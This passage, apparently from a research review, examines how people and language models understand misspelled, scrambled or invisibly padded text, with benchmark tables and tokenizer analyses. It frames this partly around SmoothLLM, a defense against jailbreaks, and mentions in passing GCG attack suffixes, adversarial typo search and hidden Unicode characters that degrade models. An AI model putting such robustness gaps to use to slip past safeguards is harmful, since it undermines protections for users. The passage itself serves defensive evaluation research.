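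Psychologists tested longer passages in the 1950s. In *The Reconstruction of Abbreviated Printed Messages* (1954), Alphonse Chapanis deleted different proportions of the characters in printed prose and had people restore the text. Their restorations quickly got worse as he deleted more, long before he reached three quarters of the characters. *The Reconstruction of Mutilated English Texts* (1957), by George Miller and Elizabeth Friedman, extended the approach to other kinds of damage.

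The noise in SmoothLLM's tests affects at most 20% of characters, well below these levels of deletion. A reader of a noisy prompt also has an advantage over Shannon's participants, who saw only the text before the missing letter. Guessing backward was nearly as accurate as guessing forward (66 correct first guesses against 70, on samples of about a hundred letters each), so the text after a gap must be about as informative as the text before it. With both available, a gap should be easier to fill than either score suggests. But many prompts are a single sentence, so few of their letters have 100 others as context.

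A wrong character is also worse than a gap, because the reader first has to notice that it is wrong. Random printable characters are usually easy to notice, because all but the lowercase letters look out of place and mark the damage much as the black dots do in the old books.

Look-alike replacements do little damage, even when they are digits. Using masked priming, Manuel Perea, Jon Andoni Duñabeitia and Manuel Carreiras found in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008) that a brief glimpse of M4T3R14L helped people recognize MATERIAL almost as much as a glimpse of the word itself. Strings with digits that did not resemble the letters they replaced helped much less.

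### Readers choose the likeliest message

To understand a damaged sentence, readers restore its letters and also use their expectations about what people tend to say. They use these expectations even when every word is intact. The leading theory of how they do this treats language as a message sent through a noisy channel, such as a bad telephone line. Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, applied this idea to sentences and argued that a rational reader should allow for uncertainty about the words themselves.

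The theory rests on Bayes' rule, which *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives in this form:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

The left side is the probability that the writer meant a certain sentence, given what the reader saw. It is proportional to the likelihood (how likely the noise was to turn that sentence into what the reader saw) times the prior (how likely anyone was to mean that sentence in the first place). Noise here includes slips by the writer and lapses of attention by the reader.

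"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle receives the daughter. The obvious alternative is that the writer left out "to" before "the daughter". Suppose people mean the sensible message 1,000 times as often as the absurd one, and writers drop a "to" once in 1,000 times. With these invented numbers, the two readings are about equally likely, so a rational reader should be undecided.

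Real readers come close to that. Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi tested such sentences in 2013 by asking questions such as whether the daughter received anything. According to the summary in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people took the sentence literally only 50 to 70% of the time when one small added or missing word could explain the absurdity. They took "The ball kicked the girl" literally more than 90% of the time, since it needs two extra words to become "The ball was kicked by the girl". MIT's *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life* gives figures of about 50% for one change and 97% for two. In the invented example, a second error as rare as the first would make the literal reading 1,000 times as probable as the repaired one.

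The number of inserted or deleted words only partly explains which sentences people mentally correct. In a 2016 experiment by Till Poppels and Roger Levy, people often read "The package fell from the floor to the table" as saying that the package fell from the table to the floor, although this correction would take four insertions and deletions. They seem to treat a swap of two phrases as a single error, at least when the phrases do not have to cross the main verb. Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mandarin. People repaired sentences most often when one missing or extra element could explain the problem, less often when two nouns had to be swapped across a preposition, and least often when they had to be swapped across the verb.

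Researchers still disagree about why people give these non-literal answers. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes one group of theories in which readers misunderstand the sentence, and another in which they understand it correctly but make a mistake while answering the question. A person who takes "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog did the biting may also have read carelessly, without weighing any probabilities. Whichever explanation is right, the practical effect on a damaged request is much the same, because the reader answers the more ordinary question.

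Evidence that people adjust to how much noise they expect supports the noisy-channel theory, since simple carelessness would not predict it. In a 2017 experiment by Gibson and colleagues, people repaired absurd sentences more often when they heard them in a foreign accent. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, varied how many absurd sentences their participants saw. Those who saw more were more likely to take them literally, as they should if absurd messages are common.

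In *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, Qian and Levy (2026) tested the theory with actual error rates. They asked 99 people, and then another 120, to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant one gift and used the wrong verb, or meant several gifts and left off an "s". Participants usually changed the verb, and did so more often when the subject was plausible as written. In "The rug under the chairs are handmade", for instance, the writer is much more likely to have meant a single rug.

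Participants corrected the verb more often than the noun, even though "gift" and "gifts" differ by only one letter while "is" and "are" have none in common. Their corrections followed speakers' real error rates, since speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun. People have apparently learned which mistakes other people make. They haven't had the same practice with random printable characters, although an earlier experiment by Rachel Ryskin and colleagues suggests that readers can adapt to the kinds of error they have just seen.

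The results may also mean that readers rely too much on their expectations. In Qian and Levy's model, the ideal exponent on the prior is 1, but an exponent of about 4.1 best fit people's corrections, which would make readers much too ready to assume the ordinary message. However, the exponent depends heavily on how expectations are measured. When Qian and Levy took the prior from the language model GPT-2 instead of from human ratings, the exponent fell to 0.56, which suggests that readers rely too little on their expectations. There is good evidence that expectations matter, but it is unclear whether people overuse them.

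Suppose a user asks for a poem about lore, but replacement noise changes the request to "a poem about lo#e". The noise was as likely to produce "lo#e" from "love" as from "lore", since either way it had to replace the third letter with "#". By Bayes' rule, the reader's choice between the two words then depends only on their prior probabilities. If 95% of such requests are about love, a rational reader will guess "love" and be right 95% of the time, but wrong every time someone wanted lore. Guessing the most probable word therefore serves people with unusual requests less well.

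When the noise happens to produce a real word, the calculation goes the other way. Suppose the reader sees "a poem about lore". Either the user wrote "lore" and the last decisive letter survived, with probability 1 − q, or the user wrote "love" and the noise replaced the V with an R, with probability q/100. The other three letters contribute equally to both. The ratio is

100(1 − q)/q,

which is 900 at q = 10%. Even a reader who knew exactly how the noise worked should accept "lore" unless love poems were more than 900 times as common. The same reader should believe "The bridge is not open" and "Take 75 mg" in nearly all circumstances. Such errors are rare, but careful reading of the sentence alone cannot correct them.

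### Measuring whether the meaning survived

When language-processing researchers alter a text to test a model, they need to check whether the meaning has changed. If it has, a different answer from the model is not an error. Researchers usually ask people to rate how similar the original and altered versions are in meaning.

Paul Michel and colleagues did this for machine translation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), and compared the ratings with automatic scores. chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that two texts share, agreed with people's ratings better than two common scores based mainly on matching words. This makes sense for misspellings, because "landl#rd" and "landlord" share most of their characters but don't match as whole words.

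Character overlap can overrate a copy when an edit turns one word into another. "The bridge is not open" differs from "The bridge is now open" by one character, and "The br#dge i7 now op&n" differs from it by three. Any score that counts changed characters will rank the reversed statement as the more faithful copy.

Another kind of score turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close two lists are. These scores can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but they tend to rate opposites as similar because opposites appear in similar contexts. Someone also has to choose the cutoff for "same meaning". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) examined two methods that cause models to make mistakes by replacing words with supposed synonyms. Both methods required high similarity scores, yet their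 edits often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. Raising the cutoffs to match human judgments and adding a stricter grammar check lowered the methods' success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

Human ratings also have weaknesses. Someone who has just read the original will find the damaged version easier to understand than someone who, like a model, sees only the damaged version. An average rating also hides rare but serious changes. If 97 copies of a dosage question are fine and three have a different dose, the average will still look excellent. Researchers can learn more about noisy prompts by showing people only the damaged text and asking them to restore it, as Chapanis did, or to answer a question that depends on the detail at risk, as Gibson and colleagues did with the candle and the daughter.

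## How well do language models understand text with typos and scrambled letters?

Researchers usually test a language model on damaged text by asking it questions with known answers, in clean and damaged versions, and comparing the scores. The drop in score varies widely with the kind of damage and the task. GPT-4 could read sentences in which every word's letters were in random order, yet swapping two characters in one word out of ten lowered the newer GPT-5.4's score on grade-school math problems by 15 points.

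### From broken translations to unscrambled sentences

Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk showed in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that misspellings broke the neural translation systems of the time, whether the errors came from a program or from people.

Training translation systems on misspelled text partly helped them handle real misspellings. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) measured this in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. On German text full of real misspellings, an ordinary German-to-English system scored 12.49, while one also trained on random artificial errors scored 23.34. The extra training recovered about half of the points lost to misspellings in German but only a fifth in Czech, and it made no significant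 difference on a separate collection of noisy text.

General-purpose language models learn from far more text, including misspellings, and by 2023 the best of them could handle much worse damage. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled sentences from news stories too recent for the models to have memorized. In the hardest version, they randomly reordered all the letters in every word except numerals. The start of one sentence, "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters", became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs".

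GPT-4 restored 418 scrambled sentences almost perfectly, reducing the number of single-character edits needed to reach the originals by 95%.

Unscrambling is an odd task, so the researchers also asked 346 multiple-choice questions about scrambled passages. A model can get some of these right without reading the passage. To allow for that, they measured accuracy with a useless passage, in which random letters replaced the original ones, and calculated

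(scrambled − useless) / (clean − useless).

GPT-4 scored 87.8%, which means that it kept nearly nine tenths of the benefit of having a readable passage.

The other models of 2023 did nearly as well as GPT-4 when the first and last letters stayed in place, but much worse when every letter could move. On algebra problems with five answer options, scrambling every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%. GPT-3.5 fell from 52.8% to 29.9%, and the older text-davinci-003 fell from 46.9% to 26.8%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

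Scrambling also destroys less information than it seems to. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) argue that few English words become indistinguishable from each other when their inner letters are scrambled, as "form" and "from" do, and that most of those are easy to tell apart in context.

### Ordinary typos in twelve languages

People who mistype a prompt hit a neighboring key, miss one, or press two in the wrong order, rather than scrambling whole words. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates these errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. It makes most of its errors in longer words and toward the middle or end of a word, and it transposes two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. On average, English speakers judged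 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences to be naturally mistyped, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard layout.

The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They added 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words.

Light noise had little effect on classification. In XNLI, a classification task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With 10 typos per 100 words, the average score of the Qwen models barely changed. Even with 70 typos per 100 words, the OLMo models' scores fell by less than 10 points.

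Scores on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school math problems, fell steadily as the noise increased. The Qwen models dropped from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest noise rate, and the Gemma models from about 48% to 33% with 40 typos per 100 words. On reading comprehension, the Qwen models fell from just over 50% to about 45% at the lowest noise rate.

Guessing explains some of the contrast between the XNLI and math scores. XNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing would score 33%, but it would solve almost no math problems. The table shows scores for one model, Gemma 3 4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. At the highest noise rate, its XNLI score was only about 10 points above guessing.

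| Typos per 100 words | XNLI, human-like typos | XNLI, random typos | Math, human-like typos | Math, random typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.8% | 56.3% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| 40 | 49.3% | 48.8% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| 70 | 43.2% | 40.7% | 38.8% | 12.0% |

The random columns are more relevant to perturbation defenses, because SmoothLLM's noise also doesn't depend on keyboard layout. Random typos were hardly worse than human-like ones for classification but far worse for math. One reason may be that models have seen many human typos in training. Another may be that the random typos changed numbers, which MulTypo never alters, whether they are digits or words such as "three". If so, some of the math problems with random typos had a different correct answer.

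Real errors from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the math score to 16.4%, nearly as much as random errors at the highest rate. Some of these edits replace one word with another, so the result overstates the harm from typos alone.

These rates count typos per word, whereas SmoothLLM's q is a percentage of characters. In the request to the landlord, replacement noise damages about one word in twelve at q = 2%, the lowest setting Robey and colleagues tested, and more than one in three at q = 10%. The reassuring results for 10 typos per 100 words therefore apply only to the mildest noise a defense would use. The results for 40 typos per 100 words are a better guide to q = 10%, but they may still be too favorable, because Zhao and colleagues left the instructions in the prompt clean, while SmoothLLM adds noise to them too.

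Typos usually lowered the scores of larger models less. With 10 typos per 100 words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest and largest OLMo models lost 9.5% and 4.3%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Training models to follow instructions and putting more worked examples in the prompt both raised scores, but neither made the models more robust to typos.

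Losses also varied by language. At the same rate, the Gemma models lost nothing in English but 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. The Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

These typos were all random, but someone who wants a model to fail can choose them deliberately. Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, used a program to search for the most damaging edits to the important words of a question. A single changed character lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B on math problems from 43.7% to 38.6%.

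### Shuffled letters, heavy typos and invisible characters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier damage in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, and have expanded the paper since first releasing it in October 2025. All the scores below come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems in English. The researchers damaged each problem in one of three ways.

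Shuffling puts all the letters of a word in random order, including the first and last. "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" becomes "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". For heavy typos, the program makes four edits to the same word. It deletes one character, replaces another with a similar-looking or neighboring one, swaps two, and inserts a random letter, which can turn "world" into "w0adl". Both methods change only words of three or more letters and leave numerals alone.

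The third method inserts one to three invisible characters after every character in the text, including spaces. These are Unicode variation selectors, which normally determine which version of a symbol is displayed. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, so a person sees the original text.

| Model | Clean | All words shuffled | Heavy typos in 30% of words | Heavy typos in all words | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
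|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 90.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 58.0% | 68.4% | 6.6% | 79.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 94.8% | 71.6% | 50.3% | 3.3% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 38.4% | 61.6% | 2.7% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 35.8% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

In thinking mode, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This usually helped, but when every word was shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 13.6 points higher without thinking mode.

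Shuffling letters lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score by 4 points, while heavy typos in the same words lowered it by 78. Shuffled words keep all their letters, but the typos destroy some. Human readers also find "jugde" easier to read than "jupte". The model comparison is uneven, though, because the heavy typos involved four edits per word. When the researchers applied each kind of edit alone, none lowered the score by more than 40 points. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least. The letter-pair models also predict that insertion does little harm to human readers' understanding.

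The models differed most with invisible characters. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B scored nearly the same with typos in 30% of words, but when the text contained one invisible character for every visible one, Llama scored 10.0% and Qwen scored 57.5%. A model's tolerance for one kind of noise therefore doesn't reliably predict its tolerance for another.

Hidden characters lowered scores much more when they varied. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when the same invisible character appeared every time and 2.2% when the program drew from all 256 invisible characters. With one invisible character per visible one, the model's score without thinking rose from 43.4% to 66.0% when the prompt told it to remove meaningless characters, and to 78.8% when the prompt included a worked example. With three invisible characters per visible one, the example raised the score only to 8.5%.

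### Newer models still lose accuracy

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and several other models on four benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, everyday physical reasoning, choosing the best continuation of a text, and math word problems (GSM8K). In 10% of the words, they either replaced one character with a neighbor on the keyboard or swapped it with the next character. GPT-5.4 is the most recent OpenAI model in these experiments, but it is no longer the company's strongest.

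| Model | Average, clean | Average, wrong keys | Average, transpositions | Math, clean | Math, wrong keys | Math, transpositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 85% | 81% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% |

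Filler words such as "um" lengthened the prompts but hardly affected the open models tested with them, so length alone was not the problem.

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on than with it off, but this is weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning amplifies the damage. They asked the OpenAI models only 100 questions per benchmark, so a single score can easily be five points off by chance, and the gap between the two averages for wrong keys is about as large as chance could produce. Qwen3-235B also did much better with thinking than without in the tests with heavy typos.

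A simpler explanation for the large losses on math is that this noise could also hit numerals, which the earlier experiments mostly protected. Among 237 problems that four smaller models had solved in their clean form, a transposition that hit a numeral led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% when all the numerals stayed intact. In some of these cases the model may have correctly solved the problem it received. If a transposition turns 24 apples into 42, a careful person would also solve the problem for 42, and the researchers would count that answer as an error.

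Noise in the relevant parts of a problem also does far more harm than noise elsewhere. In another experiment, transpositions lowered scores by 21 points when they were in the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they were in an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

The size of the losses is less certain than their direction. In the main experiment, wrong keys in 10% of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 69.8% to 51.8%. In two follow-up experiments with the same model, benchmark and nominal noise rate, the score fell from 69.4% to 64.2% and from 80% to 42%. The experiments used different samples of problems, but that alone is unlikely to explain why one loss was 5 points and another was 38.

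Evidence is mixed on whether larger models handle typos better. Llama 3.3 70B lost only about one point on GSM8K from wrong-key typos but 13 from transpositions. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests small open models, reports no clear link between size and robustness. On a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, typos lowered Phi-4's score by nearly 10% and slightly raised that of a much smaller Llama model. The rise was probably chance, but Phi-4's loss shows that a more capable model can lose more because its score starts higher.

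High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models identify what a user wants from a short command. Typos reduced accuracy more than lowercase text, missing punctuation or swapped words did, and their effect varied most from model to model. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5 7B.

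The finding that classification tolerates typos therefore does not hold for every model or task. A short command may contain only one or two words that indicate its purpose, so a single typo can remove most of the evidence for classifying it.

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and a typo can change one letter inside a block. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), such errors reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did.

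### Typos in patients' messages

People also describe their symptoms to chatbots, often in a hurry, and wrong answers there can do more harm than wrong answers to school math problems. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues studied how the wording of patients' messages affects the treatment that models recommend. Medical Economics reports that they tried nine kinds of change in more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, including typos and extra white space but also changes of style, such as informal grammar and dramatic language. None of these should affect the right treatment, but according to MIT News they can make a model's recommendations less accurate.

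A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared models with doctors on the same altered messages. The alterations changed the tone or the patient's gender, but not the spelling. Ten physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version.

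On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 10 points when the language was more colorful. Because the new wording might have altered the medical facts in some cases, the researchers also measured accuracy on only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the change. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell 14.2.

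The physicians were steady in that comparison partly because the researchers had selected cases in which most physicians agreed with the earlier verdict. The comparison still shows that models change their advice in cases where doctors as a group do not. Repeating it with typos instead of changes of tone would directly compare people and models, which the spelling experiments do not do.

### Where people and models differ

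None of the experiments on typos, scrambling or invisible characters measured how many of the damaged questions people could answer. Zhao et al. asked people only whether typos looked natural. Cao et al. and Zhuo et al. describe fully scrambled text as very hard for people but did not test this on people. Comparing people with models therefore has to rely on separate experiments with roughly similar noise.

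The human and model tests are most similar for transpositions. The Durham students read more slowly when about 40% of the words had transposed letters, but still answered the comprehension questions accurately. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, transpositions in 30% of words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 87.8% to 59.8% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost one percentage point on the same benchmark, but only 10% of the words had transpositions.

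People therefore seem to tolerate transposed letters better than small models do. The students had easier sentences and questions and unlimited time, though, so the real gap may be smaller. No comparable result exists for the strongest models at the higher noise rate.

Look-alike characters cause little trouble for people or language models. Digits that resemble letters, as in M4T3R14L, hardly hinder human readers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on 100 math problems with clean text and 93% when a fifth of the words contained the errors that scanning software makes between similar shapes.

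When words are fully shuffled, the ranking probably reverses, and models do better than people. People rely heavily on the first letter of a word, and shuffling usually moves it. A patient person could solve each word as an anagram, but few could read "tsolb of uelb frebi" at normal speed. DeepSeek-Reasoner answered 90.4% of math problems correctly when every word of three or more letters was shuffled this way.

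Invisible characters are harder for models than for humans. Adding one after every character leaves the text unchanged for a human reader, but it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 93.6% to 10.0%. Someone who judges a noisy prompt by eye will therefore overestimate how much shuffled words hurt performance, at least for the best models, and will not notice the hidden characters.

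## How do language models recover words from broken spelling?

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and the language model receives a number for each token rather than its letters. A wrong letter can therefore change which tokens the model receives. Models still recover many damaged words, partly by combining a word's tokens inside the network and partly by writing out a corrected text before they answer.

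### One letter, different tokens

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is a single token. Adding one letter to make "youneg" splits the word into two tokens, "you" and "neg". A person still sees the five letters of "young" in the right order, with one extra, while the model receives the token for a pronoun followed by a fragment unrelated to youth.

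Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several. A misspelling such as "teh" can get its own token if the sample contains it often enough, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite*. Replacement noise mostly produces strings that nobody types, so the tokenizer nearly always splits them.

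Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens change when text is corrupted, using five families of tokenizer. At a noise rate of 10%, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. But the harm depends on more than the number of changed tokens. When deletions and misspellings changed the same number of tokens, deletions shifted a model's internal representation of the text about three times as much. The fragments of a misspelled word apparently still carry some of its meaning.

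Wrong characters also break fewer tokens when they are next to each other. In the same study, grouping them into blocks of twelve halved the disruption compared with scattering them. This may be one reason patch noise weakened GCG suffixes less than replacement noise did in SmoothLLM's tests. But a single patch can also miss the suffix altogether, and that alone might explain the result.

### Broken tokens without wrong letters

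A misspelling both breaks up tokens and puts in wrong letters. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the spelling correct and forcing the tokenizer to cut the text into single characters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) did this with the math problems of GSM8K in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, the first version of their paper on heavily damaged text.

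| Model | Normal tokens | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |

The larger models' scores fell only a little, although their training data contained little or no text in this form. The smallest model's score fell by more than half.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar differences between models on 20 benchmarks. When text was split into one character per token, Qwen2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. The three models are about the same size, so size can't explain the differences. Unusual tokens helped on some tasks. Llama's accuracy at describing what a piece of code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9% with single-character tokens. Its accuracy at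 adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as they are when written with commas.

Llama 3.1 8B recognized correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces but could barely tell that their spelling was correct. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to repeat such a word, it succeeded 92% of the time. When they paired such a word with a misspelling, it picked out the misspelling only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

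The base model, which had no chat training, repeated words almost as well, but base models wrote gibberish when they had to answer a question in single-character tokens. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear". A base model continues a text in its existing style, so it probably imitated the misspellings it had wrongly detected. Training on questions and answers removed most of the problem, as long as special markers separated the user's text from the reply. A garbled answer therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to understand the prompt.

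The way a tokenizer splits misspelled text can greatly affect how well a model recovers the words. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an "A" after every character, turning "the" into "tAhAeA", the accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell to 3.2%. Oddly, inserting two letters after each character did less harm than inserting one. The tokenizer had merged many of the single "A"s with their neighbors, so the model no longer received the original letters as separate units. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate.

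Hidden characters, by contrast, usually stay separate from the letters around them. With one after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are its letters. SmoothLLM's noise consists mostly of visible characters, which can merge with their neighbors as the "A"s did, but the noise changes only a fraction of the text.

In at least one older model, Llama 2 7B, typos interfere with word recovery more than unusual token splits do. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that the model normally receives as one token and either split them at random or gave them a typo (two neighboring letters transposed, one deleted or one inserted). They then checked which word in the model's vocabulary was closest to its internal state at the last piece of each word. In the best layer, this was the original word for more than 80% of the split words but only about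 40% of the misspelled ones.

### Putting the pieces together

A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token position. A component called attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a second component then transforms each vector separately. Because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones in these models, the last token of a word is the first position where the model can combine information from all of the word's tokens.

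Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B rebuilds a word from its pieces. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". The researchers copied the output of one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. If the failed run then produced a state resembling "poor", that component must have carried information about the word. The attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, more than any other single component. The next step in the same layer combined this signal with the final piece. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested, though some needed up to ten layers.

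Whether the model recovered a word depended on where the word was split. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model made nearly the same predictions as it did for the intact word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet" as continuations, as if the "d" had begun the word "draft" or "diet". These words contained no typos, but a random typo also affects where the tokenizer splits a word, so two copies of a prompt with the same number of wrong characters can differ a lot in how well a model can read them.

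Language models seem to have an internal vocabulary larger than the tokenizer's. Kaplan and colleagues took Llama 2's hidden state at the last piece of words that the tokenizer always splits, and fed it back to the model as a single token. The model could repeat the whole word 64% of the time. For about 23% of such words, no layer produced a state that worked. A damaged technical term may therefore be harder to recover than a damaged everyday word, because some technical terms have no complete internal representation.

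Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that repair typos. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and inserted a random letter or digit into the definition's most important word. On definitions the models had solved without typos, Gemma 2 2B still answered 86% correctly and the 27B version 95%. To separate the effect of typos from the effect of broken tokens, the researchers also tested correctly spelled definitions split into as many tokens as the misspelled ones. They then identified the 0.5% of neurons (single units in the network) that reacted most specifically to typos.

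Switching these neurons off lowered the 2B model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random ones made no difference. But accuracy on clean definitions fell too, from 100% to 84%. The neurons evidently help with language in general, so this is poor evidence for a separate spelling corrector inside the model.

### Repair in writing

A model can also repair a text by writing out a clean version at the start of its answer. Zhuo and colleagues call this explicit denoising, as opposed to implicit denoising inside the network. They gave Qwen3-30B, with thinking mode off, GSM8K problems containing one invisible character for every visible one. They then used the same model to help sort its answers by whether each contained a rewritten version of the problem.

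| Prompt | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite | No rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 22.4% of answers (93% of them solved) | 44.9% (28% solved) | 32.7% (33% solved) |
| With an instruction to remove the noise | 82.2% (76% solved) | 17.2% (28% solved) | 0.5% (none solved) |
| With a worked example | 87.5% (85% solved) | 12.4% (40% solved) | 0.1% (none solved) |

With the problem alone, a correct rewrite nearly always led to the right answer, but a faulty rewrite was no better than none. Part of this link may exist because easy problems are easier both to rewrite and to solve. The instruction is a better test because it changed the model's behavior on the same problems, and the overall score rose by more than 20 points. In thinking mode, the score rose from 57.5% to 72.8%. Llama 3.1 70B, which rewrote only 5% of the problems unprompted, improved from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction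 and to 50.8% with the example. It could evidently read much more of the text than its first score indicated.

When a multiple-choice test asks only for a letter, the model cannot restate the question before answering. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, all three models kept more of their normal performance when they wrote short answers than when they only picked an option. The researchers suggest that a model benefits from being able to continue from its own normally tokenized text. If so, noise may harm tasks with one-word answers more than tasks where the model can restate the question first.

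The rewriting still depends on some repair inside the network. Qwen3-30B wrote "the" back as one token instead of copying "t", "h" and "e" one at a time, even after seeing an example that copied them separately. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long irrelevant introduction before each problem, its accuracy with invisible characters fell from 43.4% to 5.2%, while its accuracy on clean text fell by less than one point. They argue that a fixed rule, such as skipping every second character, would work equally well at any length. But a model following such a rule could lose its place more often in a long text, so this evidence is weaker than the whole-word rewriting. The correctly spelled problems in single-character tokens are a clearer case of implicit repair, because the models solved most of them without mentioning the odd tokens or restoring normal ones.

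### Does the spelling or the context do the work?

Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tried to measure how much of a scrambled word's meaning a model recovers in each layer. Their semantic reconstruction score compares two vectors, one from the intact word and one from the last piece of the scrambled word:

score at layer L = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖)

Here x_o is the vector for the original word at that layer, and x_s is the vector for the scrambled one. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

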